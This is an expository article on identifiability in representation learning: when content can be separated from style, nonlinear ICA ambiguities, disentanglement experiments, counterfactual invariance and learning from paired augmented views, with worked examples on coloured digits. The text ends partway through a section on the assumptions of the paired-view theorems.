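# Separating content from style: identifiability results and the robustness they allow

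## Content, style and identifiability

Representation learning turns raw observations, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that later tasks can use. Much of its theory assumes that a fixed process generates each observation from hidden variables. For classification, these variables divide naturally into content, which determines the label, and style, which can vary without changing the label. Theorists then ask whether a learner that sees only images can recover the content without the style, and how much tampering a classifier built on that content would withstand.

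### The model

In an image of a handwritten digit in red or green ink, the digit's shape is the content, $c$, and its colour is the style, $s$. The image is $x = f(c, s)$, where the mixing function $f$ turns a shape and a colour into pixels. The label $y$, such as whether the digit is below five, depends only on the shape. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 2,352 numbers but is determined by only a few hidden variables, so the images that $f$ can produce form a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel settings. Most pixel settings look like static and lie off this surface. An encoder $g$ maps the image to a representation $g(x)$, and the ideal encoder here would keep the shape and discard all information about the colour.

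The line between content and style depends partly on how they are defined. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) considers pairs of views, such as an image and a cropped or recoloured copy, and defines content as whatever the two views always share and style as whatever may differ between them. Content can then include more than is needed to determine the label. For example, the slant of the handwriting doesn't affect which digit it is, but slant counts as content if no augmentation ever alters it. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) makes a similar division between causes that can be manipulated in the application, such as rotation and translation, and causes that cannot, such as writing style.

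Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, distinguish core features, whose distribution within each class stays roughly the same across domains, from style features, which outside interventions can change. They admit that the distinction depends on the circumstances; for example, it is debatable whether grey is part of being an elephant. The same problem arises with digits, where a small rotation changes only the style but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9.

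Observational data are independent samples from one distribution, with or without labels, and with no record of which images belong together, which domain they came from or what anybody changed. To talk about changes at all one needs a structural causal model, in which each variable takes its value from a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. For the digits, following von Kügelgen and colleagues, it reads

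$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c, u_s), \qquad x := f(c, s),$$

with $u_c$ and $u_s$ as the noise. Colour may depend on shape (low digits mostly green, for instance), but shape never depends on colour. A style intervention replaces the middle equation and leaves content and label alone. Painting every digit green is a hard intervention, because it sets the variable to a constant; switching to a new random rule for choosing colours is a soft one. If one keeps the noise behind a particular image and changes only its style, the result is the counterfactual version of that image, the same digit in other ink, and this is how von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret an augmented copy.

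*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) used the coloured digits to show what goes wrong when a classifier is free to use style. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. Shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, because the experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on these images and 17.1% once the link between colour and label was reversed, while a network given grey images scored about 73% on both. The flipped labels make this dataset harsher than the clean model above. Colour was assigned according to the label after flipping, so it carried information about the label that shape lacked, and ignoring it lowered training accuracy by about 14 points.

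### What identifiable means

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) formally defines a model as identifiable when two different parameter values never give the same distribution over observations. It first illustrates this with a coin. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will determine it. Suppose instead that a computer draws a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so the model gives the same distribution of tosses for a mean of 1 and a deviation of 1 as for a mean of 2 and a deviation of 2, and no estimation method can tell them apart,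 however many tosses it uses.

The same thing happens to content and style in a small linear case. Let $z_1$ (content) and $z_2$ (style) be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x = Az$ for some invertible 2 by 2 matrix $A$. Now define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both new variables have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. They satisfy every assumption that the original pair satisfied, and rotating the columns of $A$ to compensate makes them yield exactly the same $x$. A learner can therefore fit the data perfectly and return $z_1'$ as the content, although half of its variance is style. Any other angle of rotation would fit the data equally well. Counting parameters also shows this, since three numbers (two variances and a covariance) describe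 the distribution of $x$ but the matrix has four entries, which leaves the angle undetermined.

The rotation trick fails with non-Gaussian sources. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Their sum can reach 2 only if both equal 1, which forces their difference to be zero. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, so the rotated pair violates the model's assumptions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) sets out the general theory. In the standard case, with an invertible matrix, no noise and independent non-Gaussian sources, the data determine the sources up to their order, their scale and sign, and a constant shift. These ambiguities are unavoidable. For example, doubling a source and halving the matching column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged. They are also harmless for most purposes, so "identifiable" nearly always means identifiable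 up to some named ambiguity.

Images come from nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that, for a general nonlinear $f$, independence and non-Gaussianity are not enough to identify the sources from observational data. The positive results rely on additional information, such as paired views.

### Blocks and coordinates

How much ambiguity a representation can have depends on what it is for. Suppose an image shows two digits on a line, at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that the positions are the content and the colours are the style. An encoder that returns $(p_1 + p_2,\; p_1 - p_2)$ keeps all the information about the positions, since half the sum of its outputs is $p_1$ and half their difference is $p_2$, and it encodes nothing about colour. But neither output is the position of a digit, and moving the first digit changes both.

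This encoder has block-identified the content. As von Kügelgen and colleagues define the term, the learned representation must equal $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so that it holds "all and only information about" the content. An encoder that returned just the sum would lose some of the content, while one that returned both positions but added a little redness to the second would include information about style.

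Component identification is stricter. Each learned coordinate must match one true coordinate, up to order and a rescaling, which in nonlinear models can be any invertible function of that coordinate. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the condition as $Z_j = \psi_j(Z^*_{\pi(j)})$, where $Z^*$ are the true variables, $\pi$ is a reordering and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of one number. The pair $(-5p_2,\; p_1^3)$ meets this condition, but the sum and difference of $p_1$ and $p_2$ do not. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) aims for roughly this kind of recovery. Its general result still leaves a linear mixture of transformed coordinates, but under further conditions the mixture often reduces to a reordering.

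Reading off or altering one hidden variable at a time requires the components. A classifier needs only the block, because if $w$ predicts the label well from $c$, then applying $h^{-1}$ and then $w$ predicts it equally well from the learned representation. This can still be a problem for robustness, since the definition requires only that $h$ be invertible, and $h$ may stretch a tiny difference in shape into a large difference in the representation.

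### Two demands on a classifier

"Robust" can mean at least two things here. One concerns changes of style. Choose a set $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions that style interventions can produce, and take the highest expected loss of the classifier $k$ over that set:

$$R_{\mathcal{F}}(k) = \sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_F\big[\ell(y, k(x))\big].$$

This is the worst-case style risk, with $\ell$ as the loss on a single example. Its value is hard to interpret without knowing which set of style changes it covers. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen limit how far the style distribution may shift, relative to the natural spread of style in the training data, and in their harshest version the limit grows without bound. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines the risk over any chosen set of interventions on a causal model. If the set for the coloured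 digits includes every way of tying colour to label, a classifier that uses only colour has a worst-case error of 100%, while the error of one that uses only shape stays constant across the set.

The other demand is robustness to small changes in the input itself. A norm-bounded perturbation adds to the image any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. A common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its full range. An attacker picks the worst $\delta$ for each image separately, and the classifier must still predict the correct label.

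Neither demand implies the other. Turning a red digit green changes the stroke's pixels by almost their whole range, far more than the 8/255 limit, but the result is still an ordinary image on the data manifold. A perturbation within the limit need not change the shape or colour, and will typically push the image slightly off the manifold, to a point that $f$ could never have produced. A classifier that compares the red and green channels over the stroke will withstand changes of 8/255 but fail completely if the colours are swapped. A neural network that receives only the grey shape is unaffected by the swap, but can still react strongly to small changes in the grey values. Schölkopf and colleagues regard the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ as a crude mathematical stand-in for the changes that a human observer would ignore.

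### Why content might bring robustness

Interest in the connection grew out of adversarial examples, inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a lasting explanation. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use any feature that helps, including ones that mean nothing to a person. They define a feature as a function $\varphi$ from images to numbers. With labels coded as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(x)]$ is clearly positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each image. They found that many features in standard datasets are useful but not robust, or "highly predictive, yet brittle". They allowed that vulnerability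 could have other sources. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since found many adversarial examples, especially among weak attacks, that do not work through predictive features of the data. They call these adversarial bugs, and attribute them to weaknesses of one trained network that other networks with the same training mostly do not share.

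Causal accounts connect brittle features to style. Zhang and colleagues define a valid perturbation as an intervention on the manipulable causes of an image that leaves the label and the remaining causes unchanged, and they treat adversarial attacks as a special case. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) attribute adversarial vulnerability to reliance on the association between style and label, though they concede that norm-bounded attacks hardly alter the style itself. Brittle features and style do not match exactly, however. Ink colour is style by any of the definitions above, yet under the 8/255 limit it is a robustly useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, at least while its association with the label holds.

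Still, the reasoning suggests that recovering the content and training the classifier on that alone would leave an attacker less to use. Schölkopf and colleagues expect adversarial examples to be harder to find when a predictor approximates the true causal mechanism, but they note that attacks may still exploit flaws in the approximation. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that adversarial robustness can emerge from faithfully modelling how labels give rise to features.

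For style interventions the hope has a short argument behind it. If the encoder has block-identified the content, then $g(f(c, s)) = h(c)$ whatever the style, so for any new style $s'$ to which the identification extends,

$$g(f(c, s')) = h(c) = g(f(c, s)),$$

and a classifier on top of $g$ gives the same answer before and after. The argument covers a norm-bounded perturbation only when $x + \delta$ happens to equal $f(c, s')$ for some style $s'$. Off the data manifold the equation does not apply, and there the hope depends on how the trained encoder happens to behave.

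## Checking whether the data can separate content from style

The argument that content protects a classifier against changes of style assumes an encoder that has already block-identified the content. Before training one, it makes sense to check whether the data can separate content from style at all. Observational data can't, unless the learner adds assumptions about how the images arose. This is clearest with unlabelled images, but it remains true when every image has a label, and even when the dataset records the style of every image.

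### Two models for the same images

Let the content be one number, $c$, which measures how nearly the loop of a handwritten digit closes, and let the style be one number, $s$, which measures hue, with red negative and green positive. Suppose that they are independent standard normal variables, and that the mixing function $f$ never gives the same image for two different pairs. The 45-degree rotation from the linear example again gives two independent standard normals:

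$$c' = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad s' = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A nonlinear mixing function can absorb the rotation just as the matrix did:

$$f'(a, b) = f\!\left(\frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Substituting $c'$ and $s'$ gives back $f(c, s)$, so every image stays the same. A learner with only the images has no reason to prefer the first model to the second.

Suppose the learner picks the second model and builds a classifier that uses $c'$ and ignores the supposed style $s'$. The task is to tell whether the loop closes ($c > 0$), and the classifier outputs yes whenever $c' > 0$. A digit with $c = 1$ and $s = 0$ has $c' \approx 0.71$, so the output is yes. Changing only the hue of its ink, to $s = -2$, gives $c' \approx -0.71$, and the output becomes no.

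On ordinary images this classifier is right 75% of the time, since $c$ and $c'$ have opposite signs over a quarter of the plane. But if a style intervention ties hue to shape through $s = -2c$, then $c' = -c/\sqrt{2}$ and the classifier is wrong on every image, while one that used $c$ would still always be right.

Adding more hidden variables doesn't help because, as Forré notes, a vector of independent standard normals keeps its distribution under any rotation, in any dimension. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that popular deep generative models tend to start from such Gaussian variables, so they have the same problem.

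### Other distributions

With linear mixing, non-Gaussian sources remove the rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains why this remedy fails once the mixing is nonlinear: a function acting on one source at a time can give that source any distribution, including a Gaussian one. Suppose that $c$ and $s$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Stretch each into a standard normal, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze each result back into a uniform variable. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the new content is

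$$c' = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(c) + \Phi^{-1}(s)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The new pair is also independent and uniform, and a suitable mixing function can undo the stretching, squeezing and rotation. But the new content depends on the old style. When $c = 0.9$, the new content is about 0.82 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.50 for $s = 0.1$.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) had already proved the general result in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*. They showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and how to construct whole families of them. One construction starts from a uniform distribution on a square and rotates the points of a disc inside the square about the disc's centre. The angle of rotation depends on a point's distance from the centre and falls to zero at the disc's edge. This rotation preserves areas, so the distribution stays uniform,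 but inside the disc each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

Researchers can overlook such constructions. In 2021, Wang and Jordan claimed that bounded hidden variables are identifiable, up to order and rescaling, if their values can occur in every combination. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues replied in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) with the swirl, which satisfies all the theorem's conditions but violates its conclusion. Wang and Jordan then added another assumption.

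A second construction leads to a stranger result. For any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recounts, there is a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the standard way to build one, the Darmois construction, which uses the conditional distribution function:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

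Let the two variables be the brightness of two pixels. For a given image, $g$ is the fraction of images with the same first pixel value in which the second pixel is no brighter than in the given image. If brightness is continuous, $g$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the first pixel's value, so it is independent of the first pixel. If independence were the only requirement, the brightness of the top left pixel could therefore count as one of the image's hidden sources. Starting from another pixel gives another solution that fits the data equally well.

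Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stated the result in the form that machine learning researchers now usually cite. Let $z$ have at least two coordinates and a density that is the product of the densities of its coordinates. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $T$, from the possible values of $z$ to themselves, such that $T(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

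$$\frac{\partial T_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new coordinate thus depends on every old one. If some coordinates of $z$ are content and the rest style, each coordinate of the new content depends on all of the old style, so block identification fails along with component identification. The theorem covers only independent coordinates, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that restriction. As they stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the two models remain indistinguishable even with infinitely many images.

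### An experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem leaves open whether practical methods find the right variables anyway. In the same 2019 work, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods based on the variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each method added its own penalty meant to keep the learned numbers separate. The team trained every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of mostly synthetic images, for a total of more than 12,000 models. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well each model separated those factors.

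The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. With a lucky seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The good runs could not be reliably identified from quantities that can be computed without knowing the true factors, such as the reconstruction error.

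The team also tried choosing settings on data where the true factors were known. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and the scoring method stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the scoring method changed too. The results on a different dataset are the ones that matter in practice, because someone who already knows the true factors has little need to discover them.

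These models were small by today's standards, and the figures are of historical interest. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The theorem does not depend on model size, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) still treats it as the obstacle any unsupervised method must get around.

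### Adding labels

Labels would resolve the ambiguity in the Gaussian example above. If the label depends only on $c$, and $s$ is independent of $c$, the best prediction from an image uses only $c$, so a classifier with enough data would learn to ignore the hue. The ambiguity returns when style carries information about the label, as in the coloured digits.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two possible worlds. Shape, colour and label each take the value 0 or 1, and the data come in equal parts from two environments, with no record of which environment each example came from. Lin and colleagues call the direct causes of the label "invariant" features and the other features "spurious", which here correspond to content and style.

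In the shape world, a fair coin flip determines the shape, and the label copies the shape 75% of the time. The colour then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. *Invariant Risk Minimization* generates its coloured digits the same way.

In the colour world, the coin determines the colour, and the label copies the colour 85% of the time. The shape then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. The pooled data have the following probabilities.

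| Which features match the label | (Shape, colour, label) | Shape world | Colour world | Total | Each triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0,0,0), (1,1,1) | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 | 0.31875 |
| Shape only | (0,1,0), (1,0,1) | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 | 0.05625 |
| Colour only | (1,0,0), (0,1,1) | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.10625 |
| Neither | (1,1,0), (0,0,1) | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.01875 |

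The distribution $P(X_1, X_2, Y)$, with $X_1$ as shape and $X_2$ as colour, is identical in both worlds because it is a product of the same numbers in a different order. A learner given the pooled data will therefore return the same rule in both, although the content is shape in one and colour in the other. A record of which environment each example came from would distinguish the two worlds. In the shape world, the link between shape and label stays at 75% across environments, while the link between colour and label moves from 80% to 90%. In the colour world, the link between colour and label stays constant instead.

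Their Theorem 1 generalises the example. Let $X_v$ and $X_s$ be the invariant and spurious features in data pooled from several environments, with $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. Then there are different features $X_v'$ and $X_s'$ that, together with some noise variables, generate the same distribution $P(X, Y)$. The new invariant features $X_v'$ include some of the old spurious ones.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. Any joint distribution factorises in any order, so one can write

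$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

and read the right-hand side as a recipe. For the digits, draw a colour first. If it is 1, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and set the label to 0 when the number is at most 0.15, which is how often that label accompanies that colour. Then use a second random number to draw the shape, with the probabilities that fit the colour and label already drawn. The output has the right distribution, and in this recipe colour is the cause. When the invariant features are several, the proof swaps just one of them with the spurious ones.

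A person would dismiss the colour world at once, because they know that ink colour doesn't determine which digit somebody wrote. The table doesn't contain this knowledge about handwriting.

Lin and colleagues also built both worlds out of digit images and trained several classifiers on each. At test time the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, so a classifier that relied on it would mostly be wrong. Ordinary training, learning from failures (LfF) and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) were not given the environments. LfF gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. EIIL guesses the environments with the help of an ordinary classifier, then looks for features that are stable across them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) received the true environments, and a reference classifier saw only the content.

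| Method | Information about environments or content | Test accuracy, shape world | Test accuracy, colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | None | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | True environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Reference | Content only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM in the shape world with less information, but it failed badly in the colour world. The method works when the ordinary classifier in its first stage relies mainly on the spurious feature. In both worlds colour predicts the label better than shape does, so that classifier relies on colour and EIIL uses shape, which is the right feature only in the shape world. Testing only on the usual coloured digits would have wrongly suggested that EIIL can find content without environments. For unknown environments, Lin and colleagues propose a method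 that uses extra information such as the time or place of each recording.

### The best accuracy a rule can guarantee

The same numbers give a limit on what any learner could achieve. Suppose the spurious feature may agree with the label at any rate from 0 to 1 at test time, and the learned rule must have a guaranteed accuracy in both worlds.

Suppose the label matches the colour 15% of the time in the shape world and the shape 25% of the time in the colour world. The label matches the shape 75% of the time in the shape world, so flipping every label there changes the match rates to 25% for shape and 85% for colour, the same as in the colour world. Shape and colour are also independent given the label in both worlds, so the two worlds contain the same images in the same proportions, with opposite labels.

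If a rule is right on a fraction $a$ of the images in the shape world, it must therefore be right on $1 - a$ in the colour world, and

$$\min(a,\, 1 - a) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No rule can guarantee more than 50% accuracy, and always answering 1 guarantees exactly that, because the labels are balanced in every version of both worlds. A learner who knows which feature is invariant can guarantee 75% in the shape world or 85% in the colour world by using that feature alone. The learner can't guarantee more, since the other feature may agree with the label half the time and so carry no information.

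Unlabelled test images wouldn't help the uninformed learner either, because in the worst case they have the same distribution in both worlds. A limit on how far style can shift does help. If the spurious feature never agrees with the label less than half the time, the best guarantee rises to about 65%. The rule that achieves this gives the shared answer when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it follows shape with probability 7/12 and colour otherwise.

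### Recording the style as well

Suppose next that the data include the colour of each digit, so that we can check directly whether a classifier's output is related to colour. Engineers often want counterfactual invariance, which is stronger than the absence of a statistical relation. It requires that the output for each image would stay the same if the digit had been a different colour. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) illustrates this with film reviews, where changing an actor's name should not alter the sentiment that a classifier assigns.

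Invariance implies certain independences. If colour depends on shape, for example, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of colour among digits of the same shape, provided that shape accounts for all of the non-causal association between colour and output. A classifier that fails this test is therefore not invariant. One could train a classifier to pass the test, but this implication alone doesn't show that a classifier that passes is invariant.

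Fawkes and Evans work through the smallest possible case. Let $Z$ be the colour, 0 for red and 1 for green, and let $Y$ be a binary output that depends on $Z$ and on unobserved noise. For any fixed value of the noise, $Y$ is one of four functions of $Z$. Suppose $Y$ passes the independence test, so that it equals 0 with the same probability $p$ for red and green digits. The probabilities of the four functions must then have the following form, with one free number $\lambda$.

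| Output if red | Output if green | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| 1 | 1 | $1 - 2p + \lambda$ |
| 0 | 1 | $p - \lambda$ |
| 1 | 0 | $p - \lambda$ |

The first and third rows produce a 0 for red digits, and their probabilities add up to $p$. The first and fourth produce a 0 for green digits, again with total probability $p$. So $\lambda$ cancels out of everything observable. It does not cancel out of the probability that recolouring leaves the output alone, which is the sum of the first two rows:

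$$P\big(Y(0) = Y(1)\big) = 1 - 2p + 2\lambda.$$

Here $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are the outputs that the same digit would receive in red and in green. With $p = 1/2$, this probability is $2\lambda$, and $\lambda$ can take any value from 0 to 1/2. Changing the ink changes no outputs when $\lambda = 1/2$ and all of them when $\lambda = 0$. Both cases yield the same data, in which half the red digits and half the green ones receive a 0.

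As an example of the second kind of classifier, suppose half the digits slant left and half slant right, independently of colour. The classifier outputs 1 for digits that are red and slant left or green and slant right, and 0 for all others. Its output is independent of colour, yet recolouring any digit flips it. Comparing red and green digits of the same slant would reveal this, but only if the tester had recorded slant. In Fawkes and Evans's example, the noise that corresponds to slant is unobserved.

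Their general result, Proposition 4.4, is that no set of independences implies any bound on $P(Y(z) = Y(z'))$, even for a binary output. Proposition 4.5 extends this to classifiers, meaning non-constant functions of the observed variables. No set of independences implies that such a function is invariant, and for binary functions, none implies any bound on how often the output stays the same.

Lopsided outputs can still give a bound. If 90% of the outputs are 0 for each colour, at most 20% of digits can change their output, but this would be just as true of a useless test. Independence is somewhat useful because, under suitable conditions, it implies that intervening on colour would leave the overall distribution of outputs unchanged, but the slanted classifier also leaves it unchanged while changing its output on every image.

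Proposition 4.4 also has a second part, which sounds worse than it is. Among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, those with exact invariance have measure zero. In the binary example, $\lambda = p$ is a single point in an interval of possibilities. It follows that one shouldn't infer invariance from a passed test. It does not follow that invariance is unattainable, since an engineer who converts every image to grey has put the classifier at that single point on purpose. (Fawkes and Evans also describe when the only invariant functions are constant.)

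### Assumptions that narrow the ambiguity

None of these results rules out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real images have structure that their theorem doesn't account for, and that a training method may naturally settle on the true variables even though others fit equally well. This tendency to favour one kind of solution is called an inductive bias, and it helps only if the true process is of that kind. We can't confirm this from the data, because the rival solutions fit them equally well. EIIL's results in the two worlds show how much success depends on this condition.

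A more explicit approach is to restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that with two hidden variables, and some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles. Independent mechanism analysis imposes a weaker condition. Let $u = \partial f/\partial c$ be the change in the image when the content changes slightly, and let $v = \partial f/\partial s$ be the change when the style changes slightly. The condition requires $u$ and $v$ to be perpendicular in pixel space.

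This goes a long way against the 45-degree rotation. Under the rotated model the corresponding directions are $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u - v)/\sqrt{2}$, and their inner product is

$$\frac{(u + v)\cdot(u - v)}{2} = \frac{\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2}{2}.$$

The rotated model meets the condition only if content and style move the image by equal amounts. Otherwise, the learner can reject it. A conformal mixing makes these amounts equal everywhere, which is why Hyvärinen and Pajunen could not rule out a rotation.

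Independent mechanism analysis excludes some rival models, but Ghosh and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind it, described it in 2022 as a first step, short of a full identifiability result. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that a form of orthogonality does make the hidden variables identifiable without supervision. Either way, the method depends on the real mixing having this property, and there is no obvious reason why changes in shape and lighting should alter a photograph's pixels in perpendicular directions.

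*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* instead assumes sparsity, meaning that each hidden variable influences only some of the observed ones. If one sensor records only $c$ and another only $s$, a rotation that mixes $c$ and $s$ makes each reading depend on both of the new variables, so a preference for sparse models rules out the rotation. The assumption suits some scientific instruments better than coloured digits, where shape and ink affect the same pixels.

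The newest reply accepts that exact identification fails and measures how much ambiguity is left. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, consider $p$ yes-or-no observations, such as test answers or black-and-white pixels, which depend on a hidden vector $z$ through

$$P(X_j = 1 \mid z) = F(\beta_j + \alpha_j^{\top} z), \qquad j = 1, \dots, p.$$

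Here $F$ is a known increasing function, while the parameters $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ and the distribution of $z$ are unknown. They prove that for almost every choice of parameters, a change in the distribution of $z$ can offset any sufficiently small change in the parameters, so the distribution of the observations stays exactly the same. This holds even if the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments of $z$ are fixed.

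But the ambiguity shrinks quickly as the observations multiply. Two sets of parameters that give the same distribution can differ by at most

$$C \exp\{-c_0 (\log p)^2\}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $c_0$, once $p$ is large enough. This falls faster than any power of $p$. If both constants were 1, which the theorem doesn't promise, the bound would be about 0.005 for 10 observations and less than a billionth for 100. Cui and Xu conclude that non-identifiability may be a much smaller obstacle to estimation than researchers commonly expect.

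Their assumptions are fairly strong for images. The observations are binary and independent of one another given $z$, the function $F$ is known, and the hidden variables affect each observation through a single weighted sum. The parameters are bounded, the observations must respond to every direction of $z$, and extreme values of $z$ must be rare. The number of hidden variables is also fixed in advance because, as Cui and Xu show, a model with one extra variable of slight influence can give exactly the same observations as a model without it. The data could therefore fail to reveal a style with only a faint effect.

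For separating content from style, the larger limitation is how Cui and Xu measure the difference between two models. They compare the inner products $\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j$, which stay the same when the hidden space is rotated, so two models that differ only by a rotation count as the same. With Gaussian content and style, adding pixels to the image therefore does not reduce the ambiguity from the 45-degree rotation. Cui and Xu note that analysts commonly remove this ambiguity by assuming independent, non-Gaussian sources, which works here because the hidden variables enter through weighted sums.

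## Learning content from paired views

A second view of the same digit rules out the 45-degree rotation. In the earlier example, the rotated model assigned a content of about 0.71 to a digit with $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, and about −0.71 when the ink changed to $s = -2$. The true content is 1 in both images. A learner that must assign the same content to both images in a pair will therefore reject the rotated model, which it could not rule out from any number of unpaired images.

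In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved three theorems that extend this reasoning to nonlinear mixing and to content and style that depend on each other. One concerns a generative model, one an encoder invertible by construction, and one an ordinary encoder of the kind engineers train. The theorem for ordinary encoders was stated slightly too strongly, and a later correction matters to anyone relying on it to build a classifier.

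### How a pair arises

The model has $n_c$ continuous content variables and $n_s$ continuous style variables, with a joint density $p_z$ for $z = (c, s)$. The original image is $x = f(z)$. The second view copies the content exactly. A random draw selects a subset $A$ of the style variables, which take new values, while the style variables outside $A$ (written $A^c$) keep their old ones:

$$\tilde c = c, \qquad A \sim p_A, \qquad \tilde s_A \sim p(\tilde s_A \mid s_A), \qquad \tilde s_{A^c} = s_{A^c}, \qquad \tilde x = f(\tilde c, \tilde s).$$

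If the style of a digit consists of hue and brightness, one pair of images might differ only in hue and the next in both. The style variables that change differ between pairs because real augmentations rarely change all of them. For example, distorting the colours of an image shouldn't move the object in it, and flipping the image shouldn't change its colours.

Engineers can't edit $s$ directly, so they edit pixels. In the model, an edit $t$ corresponds to a move from $z$ to $f^{-1}(t(x))$, which is defined only if $f$ can produce the edited image. Engineers usually augment both views, and the theorems still apply. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that augmenting both works better because the views then differ in every style variable that either edit changed.

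Content and style may be statistically dependent, and content may cause style. In the structural causal model introduced earlier, augmentation is a soft intervention that replaces $f_s$ and adds fresh randomness $u_A$ but keeps the image's content $c$ and style noise $u_s$:

$$\tilde s = \tilde f_s(c, u_s, u_A), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

The result counts as a counterfactual only if style does not influence content. If a leaky red pen made people draw rounder loops, a red digit would have had a different shape in green ink, so recolouring it without changing its shape would not produce the true counterfactual.

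Pairs also add an assumption about which feature causes the label, which was missing from the shape world and the colour world, where the same data fitted two opposite accounts of the cause. An engineer who creates pairs by recolouring the digits rather than reshaping them assumes that colour doesn't matter. The engineer can't check this assumption against the data, and in the colour world, recolouring the digits would train the encoder to discard the true cause of the label.

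### The assumptions and how they can fail

The theorems assume that the mixing function is a diffeomorphism, which means that it is smooth and invertible and has a smooth inverse. Invertibility fails if one possible hue is the colour of the paper. Every shape drawn in that hue gives the same blank image, so $f(c, s)$ is the same for all $c$, and no encoder can recover the content from it.

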